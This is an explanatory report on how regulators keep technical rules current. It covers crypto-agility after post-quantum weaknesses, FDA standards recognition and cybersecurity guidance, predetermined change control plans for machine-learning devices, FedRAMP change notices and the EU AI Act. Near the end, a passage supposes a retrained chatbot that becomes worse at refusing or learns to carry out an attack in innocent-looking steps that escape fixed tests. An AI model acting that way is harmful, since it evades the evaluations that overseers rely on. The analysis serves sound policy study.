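The replacements may fail too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a candidate for a future post-quantum signature standard. Shortly before the NSA's advisory, Anthropic published research on the mathematics behind two of the standards NIST has already issued. It found no practical break, but Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that the company is now "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. According to the December 5 statement, these papers are unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses.

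A buyer who can't be sure which algorithm will last should choose systems that make it easy to switch, a property called crypto-agility. In such a system, programs request a signature from a shared library, and an administrator sets the library's algorithm in one place. The organisation also keeps a list of everywhere it uses cryptography and buys devices whose software it can update. Git, the tool most programmers use to track versions of their code, had none of this flexibility for SHA-1 and used SHA-1 fingerprints to name every file and version. Its developers started designing a replacement after the 2017 collision, but years later most projects still used the old names.

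Organisations can also run an old and a new method together, so that an attacker has to break both. NIST permits this "hybrid" approach for agreeing on keys, although it takes more computing power and the added complexity can introduce mistakes.

Flexibility also carries a risk, which the POODLE attack exploited in 2014. Most browsers and servers already supported something better than SSL 3.0 but kept SSL 3.0 so that they could still work with old equipment. An attacker who disrupted the connection a few times could make both sides fall back to SSL 3.0. Adding a newer protocol had not protected those users because nobody had yet set a date for switching off the old one.

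## How has medical device regulation kept requirements current between laws?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medical devices in the United States. It lists which edition of each technical standard it accepts as evidence of safety, and often the date when it will stop accepting an older edition. The law behind those lists changes far less often. Since 1976, it has required a "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective, and that wording applies to both hip implants and pacemakers that doctors adjust by radio.

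### Four layers of rules

American device makers work with four kinds of text:

- The statute is the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.
- The FDA's regulations include one on quality, which covers how companies control design, production and complaints. To change a regulation, the FDA normally has to publish a proposal and consider the public's comments.
- In guidance, the FDA describes what evidence it would like to see.
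- Recognised standards come from bodies such as ISO and IEC. A company can declare that its device conforms to one, as a way of showing that it meets part of the law.

Suppose a company makes a pump that delivers drugs into a patient's vein. The statute requires the pump to be safe and effective, and the quality regulation requires the company to check its design. FDA guidance recommends analysing how someone might hack the pump, and a recognised standard describes how to test it for the risk of electric shock. The company sends the results to the FDA in an application, usually a "510(k)", in which it argues that the new device is equivalent to one already on sale.

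### How the FDA swaps one edition for another

FDA's *Recognition and Withdrawal of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2020) describes the procedure:

1. Anyone can ask the FDA to recognise a standard. The request gives the title, the products it would apply to and the scientific or legal reasons.
2. The FDA has 60 days to decide, a limit that Congress set.
3. It can recognise the whole standard, part of it or none of it. For partial recognition it names the clauses it rejects and gives its reasons. It can reject a method that is scientifically unsound or conflicts with the law.
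4. It adds the edition to a public database with a recognition number and an information sheet. The formal notice in the government's official journal can follow later, since the FDA has to publish its list only once a year.
5. When a new edition comes out, the FDA reviews the changes. If it accepts them, it can set a transition period in which companies may use either edition.
6. After the transition it withdraws the old edition and stops accepting declarations based on it in new applications.

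The FDA sets the transition period by weighing the harm to public health from waiting against the difficulty of the change for companies. It can skip the transition period in an emergency. Johner Institute, a German consultancy, gives the example of ISO 18562-2, a standard for measuring particles that breathing equipment releases into a patient's air. The FDA accepted the 2017 edition until July 5, 2026, about 28 months after the 2024 edition came out.

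The FDA examines each edition of a standard before accepting it, so this arrangement is slower than CISA's list of exploited flaws, where a new entry can appear within 24 hours. The FDA's review prevents a committee in Geneva from changing American requirements by itself. The FDA can also recognize only part of a standard, so it doesn't have to reject the whole standard because of one bad clause.

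The FDA's standards for electrical equipment include general standards and standards for particular products. Committees usually update the general ones first, so a product standard can cite an old edition of a general one. In such cases, the FDA lets companies use the newer edition, provided the agency has recognised it.

However, a new edition doesn't affect devices that the FDA has already cleared. A company can still sell a ten-year-old design tested against a withdrawn edition, so the database keeps only new applications current.

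### When comment comes first

The FDA sorts its guidance into two levels. Level 1 covers new interpretations and significant policy changes, and the FDA normally publishes a draft and collects comments before issuing a final version. Level 2 covers minor changes and technical clarifications (DLA Piper, *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance*, 2026), and the FDA can issue it immediately. People can comment on any guidance at any time, but the FDA doesn't have to act on the comments until it next revises that guidance.

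A company may ignore FDA guidance if it can meet the law in another way, but few do so without good reason, because the agency that wrote the guidance will also judge the application. *Medical Device Security Offers Proving Ground for Cybersecurity Action* (Dempsey, 2022) says that companies read guidance as the FDA's evaluation criteria and take even drafts seriously. Adam Shostack, a specialist in software security, called the FDA's 2023 cybersecurity guidance "roughly mandatory" in *FDA Final Cyber Guidance is out*.

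### Nine pages, then fifty-seven

The FDA's cybersecurity guidance for new devices shows how this works over a longer period.

| Version | Length | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Final, October 2014 | 9 pages | First list of security documents to include in an application |
| Draft, October 2018 | 24 pages | Two risk tiers; a list of software and hardware components |
| Draft, April 2022 | 49 pages | No tiers; a list of software only; security at every stage of a product's life |
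| Final, September 2023 | 57 pages | More detail on the software list; references to a new law |
| Final, June 2025 | – | A section on how to comply with that law |
| Final, February 2026 | – | References to the new quality regulation |

In FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2014), the agency asked companies to list the security risks they had considered, justify their safeguards and show which safeguard dealt with which risk. It suggested measures such as avoiding one built-in password for every unit. It also wrote that it would typically not need to review software changes made only to improve security, so companies could fix flaws without waiting for approval. (For larger changes, a company can ask the FDA to approve a change control plan in advance.)

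The document soon looked inadequate. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack, in which attackers scrambled files and demanded payment, hit hospitals and medical devices in many countries. Researchers later found flaws in networking software that many manufacturers had bought from suppliers and built into their products. Hospitals often couldn't tell which of their machines contained the software.

FDA's draft *Content of Premarket Submissions for Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2018) had already proposed a remedy in the form of a "cybersecurity bill of materials" listing the components in a device that attackers might exploit. The list included hardware, which companies objected would be much more work. The draft also sorted devices into two tiers. According to RAPS (2018), a professional society for people who deal with regulators, the higher tier was for connected devices, such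 as pacemakers, where an attack could directly harm several patients.

The FDA never finalised that draft. It began again in 2022 with a draft that asked for a list covering only software (Al-Faruque, 2022, *Third time's a charm*). Suzanne Schwartz, who led the work at the FDA's device centre, said most flaws would be in software anyway. The agency also dropped the tiers after companies argued that it didn't need them. The new draft recommended at least 46 security controls, by Dempsey's count, and introduced the idea of a secure development process that runs from design to disposal.

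In the final version of its premarket cybersecurity guidance, the FDA asked for a machine-readable software list with each component's end-of-support date. Al-Faruque (2023), in *FDA premarket cybersecurity guidance clarifies SBOM requirements*, quotes FDA adviser Jessica Wilkerson as saying that cybersecurity is "not a static characteristic of a device".

The 2014 text had by then been in force for almost nine years, longer than even the eight-year lag possible for an ISO standard. Comments were only part of the reason. Schwartz said in April 2022 that the final version probably wouldn't come out that year, because offices outside the FDA's control also had to clear it. Companies could see from the drafts what the agency wanted, so they probably changed their practices before the final text came out. But the FDA had marked the 2018 draft "Not for Implementation", and a company that preferred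 the nine-page 2014 text could cite that label.

The later updates were much faster. The new quality regulation took effect on February 2, 2026, and the FDA reissued its cybersecurity guidance the next day under the Level 2 procedure. The changes mostly replaced references to the old regulation (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*).

The current text, FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), also relies on separately maintained lists. It refers readers to the FDA's database for the current edition of each standard and recommends that companies plan how to deal with the flaws listed in CISA's catalog. The text doesn't need editing when either list changes.

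### Why the FDA still wanted a law

Guidance worked well when companies wanted to satisfy the FDA's reviewers, but less well after a device was sold. In 2021 Schwartz told MedTech Dive, a trade news site, that only a small percentage of the industry had a process for receiving reports of flaws and warning customers. The FDA also had no clear power to demand proof that a company could update its device. Schwartz thought a law would "level the playing field", because careful companies were paying for work that their competitors could skip.

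The FDA officially held that no statute expressly required device makers to address cybersecurity. Dempsey disagreed; he thought the existing duty to ensure safety already covered cybersecurity, because an insecure pump can be unsafe. His reading is reasonable, but a company that refused to cooperate could have made the FDA defend it in court, device by device.

Congress settled the matter in December 2022 by adding section 524B to the statute. The text, in U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, requires anyone applying to sell a "cyber device" to:

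- submit a plan for finding and dealing with security flaws after the device goes on sale;
- maintain processes that give a reasonable assurance of security, and provide updates on a justified regular schedule, or as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks;
- give the FDA a list of the software components;
- meet any further requirements that the health secretary sets by regulation.

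Wilkerson said that the FDA's guidance had already included the specific measures. The new law made them enforceable but left most of the detail to the FDA. For instance, it doesn't say how many months can pass between updates on a "regular" schedule. In its guidance, the FDA says this depends on risk, and that a hacked surgical robot may be more dangerous than a hacked thermometer. The wording can therefore stay the same as threats change, but an inspector can check a three-day deadline like CISA's much more easily than a "reasonably justified" one.

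The final law was narrower than the House of Representatives' version of June 2022. The House bill covered devices that contained software, could connect to the internet or had features open to attack, while the enacted law covers only devices that meet all three conditions. The FDA has read the internet condition broadly, so a USB port that technicians use for repairs is enough to meet it. The House bill would also have put the software list in the device's labelling, where hospitals could see it. The enacted law requires companies to give the list to the FDA, but sharing it with hospitals remains a recommendation. Schwartz had argued in 2021 that the list would do little good if it stayed in the manufacturer's files.

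The duties applied to applications from March 29, 2023, 90 days after the law passed. In *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2023), a notice published the next day, FDA said that until October 1 it would generally not refuse applications solely because they lacked the new information. It didn't ask for comments first because a normal comment period would have outlasted the 90 days. From October, it could turn away an incomplete application before reviewing it. According to FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, an electronic 510(k) also goes on hold if its cybersecurity section lacks accurate answers or the relevant attachments.

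Congress also told the FDA to review its cybersecurity guidance within two years, in consultation with CISA, and to ask manufacturers, hospitals and patient groups for their views. Outsiders could hold the FDA to that deadline. The FDA must then review the guidance "periodically thereafter as appropriate", a duty that resembles the promises of regular review that McCray and colleagues found agencies rarely kept.

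### Have devices become safer?

Nobody appears to have published a good comparison of device security before and after the new law, or a count of the applications the FDA has refused under it. A count would be easier to produce, but it would show only how many companies left documents out, because at the refusal stage the FDA checks only whether an application is complete enough to review. The FDA assesses the quality of the company's security during the full review.

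The evidence on harm is also limited. GAO's *Medical Device Cybersecurity* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors, cites the health department's view that available data on hospital incidents don't show that attackers commonly get in through flaws in medical devices. The department still considers the devices a concern. If attackers mostly get in by other routes, such as stolen passwords, safer devices would do little to reduce the number of attacks. They could still limit the damage, since a hospital under attack needs its pumps and scanners to keep working.

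The 2022 law has limited effect on old equipment because, as GAO notes, it is not retroactive. It covers an existing device only when the manufacturer makes a change that needs a new application, so a company can avoid the new duties by leaving an insecure product unchanged. Dempsey cites an FDA estimate of 233,000 types of device on the American market. Some simple devices never need an application, and *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* notes that the EU and South Korea also let low-risk devices onto the market without a substantive security review.

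The FDA also needs enough staff to review what companies send. In 2022 its device centre was clearing or approving an average of 12 new or modified devices every working day, and the agency had asked Congress to fund six more people to work on device cybersecurity. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) had earlier concluded that the FDA's procedures for handling security problems in devices already on sale were insufficient. The FDA disputed that conclusion but accepted the recommendations.

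### Two standards that stood still

Recognition helps only if somebody writes a new edition of the standard. IEC 62304, a standard for developing and maintaining medical device software, requires a company to plan the work, write down what the software must do, test it and keep track of problems. It sorts software into three classes by how badly a failure could hurt someone, and requires more thorough work for the more dangerous classes.

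IEC published the standard in 2006 and amended it in 2015. A proposed second edition would have extended it to health software in general, but too few national members supported it in 2021. The committee started again and aimed to publish in 2026, twenty years after the first edition.

The delay did less damage than those dates suggest, because IEC 62304 covers the process of writing software and doesn't prescribe a programming language or a particular test, so a team can follow it while using modern tools. Machine learning is a bigger problem because the standard has no step for checking training data. A company could complete every step and still train a skin cancer detector almost entirely on pictures of pale skin.

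Other documents have filled some of the gaps. In 2021 IEC published IEC 81001-5-1, a separate standard on security work during the life of health software. It follows a sequence of activities similar to the one in IEC 62304, so a company can add the security tasks to the process it already has. This approach resembles a NIST overlay, and it let IEC avoid waiting for agreement on a new edition of the older standard. However, it gives small manufacturers another standard to buy and read.

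Most of the text of the FDA's old quality regulation for medical devices dated from 1996. In February 2022 the agency proposed replacing it largely with ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management at device companies, and the change took effect four years later. For legal reasons, the new regulation cites the 2016 edition of the standard, which was almost ten years old when it became binding in the United States.

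The FDA describes this edition as representing current international expectations, and a company that sells in several countries now has fewer conflicting rules to follow. But if ISO publishes a new edition, American law will still require the 2016 one until the FDA amends the regulation. The last amendment took four years from proposal to effect, including two years for companies to prepare. The FDA could decide within 60 days whether to add the new edition to its database of recognised standards, but that wouldn't change the regulation. Until the regulation was amended, a company might have to satisfy one edition for American inspectors and another for foreign ones.

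Fixed requirements are tolerable in quality management because the right way to investigate a complaint changes slowly. A regulation tied to a ten-year-old list of computer attacks would be far worse.

### Europe's "state of the art"

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art" and to develop software in line with it. The phrase refers to what specialists currently accept as good practice, which needn't be the most advanced technique available. The duty therefore changes as good practice does. If specialists stop accepting a method of protecting passwords, manufacturers can no longer rely on it, even if the law's text hasn't changed.

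A company still has to know what the state of the art is before it designs a product, and it is supposed to learn this from harmonised standards. These are European standards that the European Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. But when the regulation began to apply, no standards had been cited for it. The European standards bodies had turned down the Commission's first formal request in 2020 and accepted a second only in 2021.

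The Commission cited the first five standards in July 2021, all on sterilisation or biological safety. In 2022 it added the European versions of ISO 13485 and of the main risk management standard. Software developers waited longer for their standard to be cited. They kept using IEC 62304 because auditors accepted it as good practice, although it didn't give them the legal presumption of conformity under the new regulation.

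Guidance filled the gap here too. The Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of experts from national authorities, issued cybersecurity guidance in December 2019, well before the regulation applied. *Securing the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT)* (2025) notes that an annex to this guidance gives examples of how a security risk can become a safety risk. The group also advised that recent editions of standards can reflect the state of the art even if the Commission has not cited them. A company could therefore have to choose between an older edition that carried a legal presumption of conformity and a newer one that its auditor preferred.

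The European wording kept the duty current but left some uncertainty about what it requires. Private certification companies, which EU governments appoint to check riskier devices, have to judge what specialists now accept, and two of them may disagree. An American company can look up which edition of a standard the FDA accepts and when that will change. In practice the demands are fairly similar. The comparison of American, European and Korean rules found that all three call for risk assessments, traceable security requirements and evidence of testing, and differ mainly in how they present them.

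### Is guidance a way round the legislature?

Guidance lets officials create obligations that no legislature voted for. The FDA can call its 46 controls recommendations, but it also decides whether a company may sell its product. A company that disagrees may have no decision to challenge until the FDA rejects its product, losing months of sales in the meantime. Dempsey adds that companies and FDA staff in effect negotiate which controls a device needs, so competitors and patients may never learn what the FDA accepted.

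The FDA's cybersecurity series supports the usual defence of guidance, that an agency can correct it quickly, only for small corrections. The FDA updated references to a regulation in a day but took almost nine years to replace the 2014 text. It was slow partly because it consulted people, and companies persuaded it to drop the hardware list and the risk tiers. The consultation weakens the complaint that guidance avoids scrutiny, but it also shows that companies with staff to write comments can get requirements removed.

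Guidance is most useful for trying out a requirement before making it binding. The FDA recommended component lists and update plans for years, learned which parts companies could manage, and then asked Congress to require a few of them. Until the law took effect, companies could sell poorly protected devices, some of which hospitals will use for many years. But if Congress had copied the 2018 draft into the statute, removing the hardware list that the FDA abandoned in 2022 would have required another act of Congress.

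## Can a regulator approve a product's future changes in advance?

Machine learning software can improve each time its maker retrains it on data from new patients. But a company generally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that this is because the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards.

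The FDA took a median of 151 days to clear the AI devices that went through its 510(k) route in 2024, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025). A company that retrained its model every three months would finish the next version before the FDA had cleared the last one. It could stay compliant without another review by leaving the old version in hospitals, but patients would get worse software.

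The FDA's predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a company get future changes to its product, and the tests for them, approved in the original application.

### From a discussion paper to a law

The FDA proposed the idea in a discussion paper in April 2019. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the device statute, in the same package that created the cybersecurity duties. The FDA issued draft guidance in April 2023. The final version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), came out on December 4, 2024, more than five and a half years after the discussion paper.

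Companies didn't have to wait for guidance. Kathryn Drzewiecki, who leads the digital health policy team at the FDA's device centre, explains in RAPS's *Experts* that the statute's provisions took effect without it. They also apply to every kind of device, not only to AI. The FDA published draft guidance on plans for other devices in August 2024, and Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists finalising it among the agency's priorities for 2026.

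Section 515C sets two limits. The changed device must stay within its original intended use. A competitor that wants to show its own product is equivalent to the device must compare it with the version the FDA reviewed, not a later version made under the plan. Without this second limit, a series of products could be judged equivalent to software that no reviewer had seen.

The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025. According to The FDA Group (2025), in *RA/QA News Roll*, the agency removed references to Biden-era AI policy. The 2024 edition had cited the "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" and taken its definition of AI from Biden's 2023 executive order. The procedure seems unchanged. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) still recommends a three-part plan, and a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) describes the same steps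 as before. As with NIST's AI framework, a change of government prompted the revision.

### What goes into a plan

The description of modifications lists each planned change. The FDA asks for a small number of specific changes that the company can test. For each one, the company states how often it expects to make it, whether software or a person will carry it out, and whether every device gets the same update or each hospital gets its own. Typical changes include retraining to improve accuracy, adding compatibility with another brand of scanner, and improving performance for a group of patients on whom the company previously had too little data.

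In the modification protocol, the company explains how it will collect new data, retrain the model, test it against set pass marks, and deliver the update to users. The company has to keep its test data away from the people and programs that train the model. The invented AI standard with 500 published questions had no such protection. The company also explains how newer data will supplement or replace old data, so that the test still represents current patients. If a retrained model fails and the company can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, it records the result and doesn't release the update.

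The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, then of all the changes together. Two updates that are harmless on their own can interact badly, for example if one makes an alarm more sensitive and the other connects it to a noisier sensor.

The FDA wants companies to compare each new version with the original device as well as with the previous version. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of emergencies and each update is allowed to lose up to three percentage points. If the company compared each version only with the one before, the monitor could fall to 75% after five updates and still pass every test. Comparing each version with the original too would keep it at 87% or above.

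A plan is optional, but a company must follow it once the FDA has authorised it. If the company changes a device in breach of its plan, the device generally counts as "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the statute, and the FDA can have it seized. Changing the plan itself will generally require a new application.

This arrangement depends heavily on the company's quality controls, since the company runs the tests and decides whether the update has passed. For the riskiest devices, the FDA must refuse a plan if the manufacturer's quality system doesn't meet the regulation. The agency can withhold clearance for 510(k) devices only where the failings could seriously endanger health.

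### A monitor that learns something new

The FDA's guidance uses six hypothetical devices as examples. One is intensive care software that reads signals such as blood pressure and heart rhythm and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it catches) within a set margin of the original version's.

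The guidance uses letters in place of numbers, so assume that the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is three points. The company tests the retrained model on 2,000 emergencies and it catches 1,800, again 90%. Allowing for chance, the true figure probably lies between about 88.7% and 91.3%. The low end is above the 87% minimum, so the model passes this part of the test. With only 200 emergencies, the same 90% score would give a range of about 86% to 94%. The model might then be worse than the plan allows, so the company couldn't release it.

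If the false alarm rate has also fallen significantly, the company updates the labelling, informs users, files its records and installs the new version without applying to the FDA.

In the FDA's other scenario, the company retrains the model and finds that sensitivity and false alarms haven't changed, but the model can now predict instability before it begins. To advertise this, the company needs a new application, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. Nobody has agreed, for instance, how early a warning must come to be useful, or how to count a warning if a nurse then intervenes and the patient stays well.

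Other examples in the guidance show how narrow the permission is:

| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion software for doctors | Running on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specification | Using a thermal camera, or offering a version to patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |
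| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Spotting collapsed lungs as well |

The ventilator case is the strictest. The company had listed the change and carried it out, but it couldn't use the planned reference standard (the source of the right answers against which it scores the model). In the FDA's view, this too needs a new application. Without that requirement, a company could look at its data and then choose a reference standard that makes a poor model look good.

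At least one product, Fibresolve, has used its pre-approved plan for changes. It helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to its diagnostic model. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on patients whose data had not been used in training. Before release, the developers also had to check that it did no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

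A plan could in principle let a device keep learning by itself in the hospital, and the FDA is willing to consider this. But according to Healthcare Dive, an FDA official said in November 2024 that the agency had not yet authorised any such device. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) write in *AEGIS* that marketed devices are still generally "locked", so they change only when the manufacturer releases a new version.

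### Few devices carry a plan

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) looked for these plans among 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. It found 43, or 5.4%, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The earliest dated from the third quarter of 2023.

Other counts are higher. Almarie and colleagues found plans in the public summaries of 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, counted plans for 30 of 295 clearances in 2025, or 10.2%, in its *2025 Year in Review* (2025). It used AI to identify the devices and warns that it may have missed some.

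The two annual counts already add up to 58 plans, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years, so these figures can't all be right if they measure the same thing. The researchers may have defined an AI device or a plan differently. The apparent fall between 2024 and 2025 therefore isn't evidence that companies are losing interest. In every count, at least five out of six devices have no plan.

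In the 2024 data, 15 of 125 radiology devices had a plan (12%), compared with 13 of the 43 devices from all other specialties (30%). American companies included plans for about 24% of their devices and foreign companies for about 11%. Radiology has by far the most AI devices, so its lower rate suggests that the FDA's familiarity with a type of AI doesn't by itself lead to plans, though the numbers are small.

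Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers remain unidentified. One likely reason is that a start-up trying to sell its first product may not know what it will want to change in two years. Another is that writing the plan takes work, and if the FDA and the company can't agree on it, the FDA may authorise the device only after the company withdraws the plan. A company that updates its model every other year could reasonably prefer a five-month review for each update.

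Nobody appears to have published a breakdown of the changes that authorised plans allow. Drzewiecki said only that the FDA had seen many types of modification. Outsiders could in principle compile a breakdown from the public summary of each device. The FDA recommends that these summaries describe the planned changes, the tests, the criteria for passing them and how users will be told about updates, but leave out trade secrets.

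In practice, the summaries are often incomplete. Of the 43 plans in the three-year study, 90% had a public list of modifications, 83% a protocol, 74% a plan for notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. About a dozen lacked at least one of these. Where companies said how they would notify users, 70% named changes to the labelling or instructions and only 30% mentioned writing to users directly, although a busy radiologist is much more likely to read a letter than a revised manual.

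The public record contains even less about what happens next. The company records each update in its own quality system. The FDA expects a summary of past updates when the company next applies for a change outside the plan, but doesn't intend to review those updates again. A hospital can read the current labelling, but a researcher would have no obvious place to find out how many updates companies had made under all these plans.

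### Has anyone measured safety?

The existing published studies count documents, and none appears to have measured whether devices with plans are safer or whether updates made under a plan have helped or harmed patients.

Adverse event reports, the usual source of safety data, wouldn't be much help. The FDA collects them when a device injures someone or malfunctions, but Afdideh and colleagues point out that a gradual loss of accuracy isn't a reportable event. If a model that caught 90% of tumours now catches 84%, each missed tumour looks like an isolated error, and often nobody knows that the software should have found it. They cite a review of 943 reports on 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023, which concluded that the reporting system was insufficient for assessing their safety.

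Critics also complain that American and European rules set requirements without explaining how to meet them. The rules don't specify, for example, how large a drop in accuracy should make a company go back to the previous version. The FDA leaves this to each plan because an error that is tolerable in one device could be fatal in another.

Afdideh and colleagues built a monitoring system to show that the gap can be filled. They tried it on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using records from two hospitals. In one round, the new version's sensitivity was 70.2%, above the fixed minimum of 66% but 2.1 points below the original model's. It would have passed if the minimum were the only requirement, but the system also allowed a loss of no more than 1.5 points, so it sent the new version for clinical review.

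The system also looked for changes in the patient population. With batches of 500 patients, it recognised every batch from the other hospital and raised no false alarms on batches from the original one. It was much less reliable with batches of 25, so a small clinic could wait a long time for a warning. The system can't yet detect a change in how symptoms relate to the disease, which might happen if a new variant of an infection appeared. The researchers tested the monitoring on stored records, with thresholds they chose for illustration, so the test can't show whether patients do better.

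A useful study would compare the error rate of a device with a plan at the same hospitals before and after an update, and do the same for similar devices without plans. That would be hard to do now because only a few dozen plans exist and there is no public list of the updates.

### FedRAMP's alternative: notice without permission

FedRAMP faced a similar problem because cloud companies change their products constantly, and its older process made them ask for approval before each significant change. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), part of its new rulebook, mostly lets companies give notice of these changes instead of asking for approval. The company sorts each change into a category, which determines whom it must tell and when.

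| Category | Example | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary security patches | No formal notice |
| Adaptive | Replacing a scanning tool with a similar one | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Moving large amounts of federal data to another data centre | Give notice 30 and 10 business days before starting, then within 5 business days of finishing and of completing the checks |
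| Change of certification class | Moving the whole service to a different class | Get a new assessment |

FedRAMP can still make a company wait longer or submit significant changes for approval if the company is under a corrective action plan or has made some other agreement with FedRAMP. A company with a good record therefore has more freedom. In an emergency, any company can make the change at once and do the paperwork afterwards.

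Companies that already hold certificates don't have to follow these rules until 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how well companies classify their changes.

FedRAMP's approach can handle a change nobody foresaw, which a PCCP can't, but it lacks a test agreed in advance. The FDA knows before it authorises a device what score a retrained model must reach, while a government agency using a cloud service may learn of an adaptive change two weeks after it happened. Thirty business days' notice of a transformative change is more useful because it gives the agency six weeks to ask questions or move sensitive data elsewhere, although it doesn't give the agency a veto.

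The company also classifies its own change. It has to keep records of that decision and show them to FedRAMP on request, but a company in a hurry has a reason to call a borderline change adaptive.

### Would it work for general-purpose AI?

The EU has extended the idea beyond medicine. Under its AI Act, a substantial change to a high-risk AI system requires a new conformity assessment, unless the provider defined the change in advance and documented it during the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law doesn't say how much detail the provider must give. If a sentence such as "we will improve the model" were enough, providers could exempt almost any change. The exemption will suit products with a narrow and stable job if the EU wants as much detail as the FDA does.

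A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, has no single job. The FDA can ask for a few specific changes because a feeding tube program does one thing, and the company can say what a better version would do. Training a new general-purpose model changes performance on thousands of tasks at once, most of which the developer has never tested. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that, for medical devices, a change plan does not permit new intended uses or "unrestricted model replacement". Developers of general-purpose AI normally replace the model when they release a new generation.

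A deeper difficulty is that retraining can produce abilities the developer did not plan. The intensive care monitor became able to predict instability during retraining meant for something else. The FDA's rules could deal with this because the company noticed the ability and wanted to sell it. If the company had said nothing and left the display unchanged, the prediction would have stayed inside the software without affecting patients' care. But a chatbot's users can use a new ability as soon as one of them discovers it, whether or not the developer advertises it.

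A change plan could improve on the invented standard by testing every new version with fresh, secret requests instead of the 500 published ones. This would catch a version that had become worse at refusing, but not one that had learned to carry out an attack in innocent-looking steps, because nobody had put that ability in the plan or written a test for it.

The approach is more promising where a company builds a general model into a product with a fixed purpose. A hospital program that uses such a model only to flag feeding tubes on X-rays has an intended use and a measurable error rate. Its maker could plan to replace the underlying model and test the result, much as it would after retraining. The plan would cover only the X-ray program, though, and a regulator would have to check that staff couldn't use the underlying model for anything else.

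FedRAMP's categories look easier to transfer because they don't require anyone to foresee a change, but its examples for AI depend mainly on where government data goes. Adding a model to an approved AI service counts as adaptive if no new service gets access to the data. Training on agencies' data, or connecting a new outside service, counts as transformative. A provider could therefore add a far more capable model and tell its customers up to ten business days later. FedRAMP also treats a change as transformative if it alters the service's risk profile. A big jump in ability might do that, but the provider would first have to find out what the new model can do.

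## Why did the EU postpone its high-risk AI rules to wait for standards?

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has special rules for "high-risk" AI systems. The rules were due to apply on August 2, 2026 to uses that the Act lists, such as ranking job applicants, and a year later to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first date, moved the two dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The European Parliament and Council explained in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that they did this mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that were supposed to enforce the rules were both late.

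### Essential requirements and harmonised standards

Since 1985 the EU has kept technical detail out of many product laws. Legislators write broad "essential requirements", and the Commission asks one or more of the three European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write standards that show companies how to meet them. Once the Commission has checked a standard and cited it in the Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply, as with medical devices.

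A company may ignore the standard and prove its compliance in some other way, but Adam Leon Smith, an AI standards specialist, describes this as more complex and more costly.

A committee can revise a standard without a change in the law, which should suit a technology that changes quickly. But the Commission cites a particular edition, so a new edition gives companies no presumption of conformity until the Commission has assessed and cited it too. The Commission can also withdraw the citation of a bad standard after a formal objection from a member state or the European Parliament, but that doesn't supply a better one.

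### One requirement with a standard and one without

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications. The Act doesn't specify whether the software may wrongly reject 2% of qualified applicants or 10%, or how to count a wrong rejection. A standard is supposed to supply the measures and tests. If the company used them and recorded the results, it would be presumed to comply with the parts of Article 15 that the standard covers. The European Commission set this limit in its 2025 request for standards, so a cybersecurity standard would give the company no presumption about accuracy.

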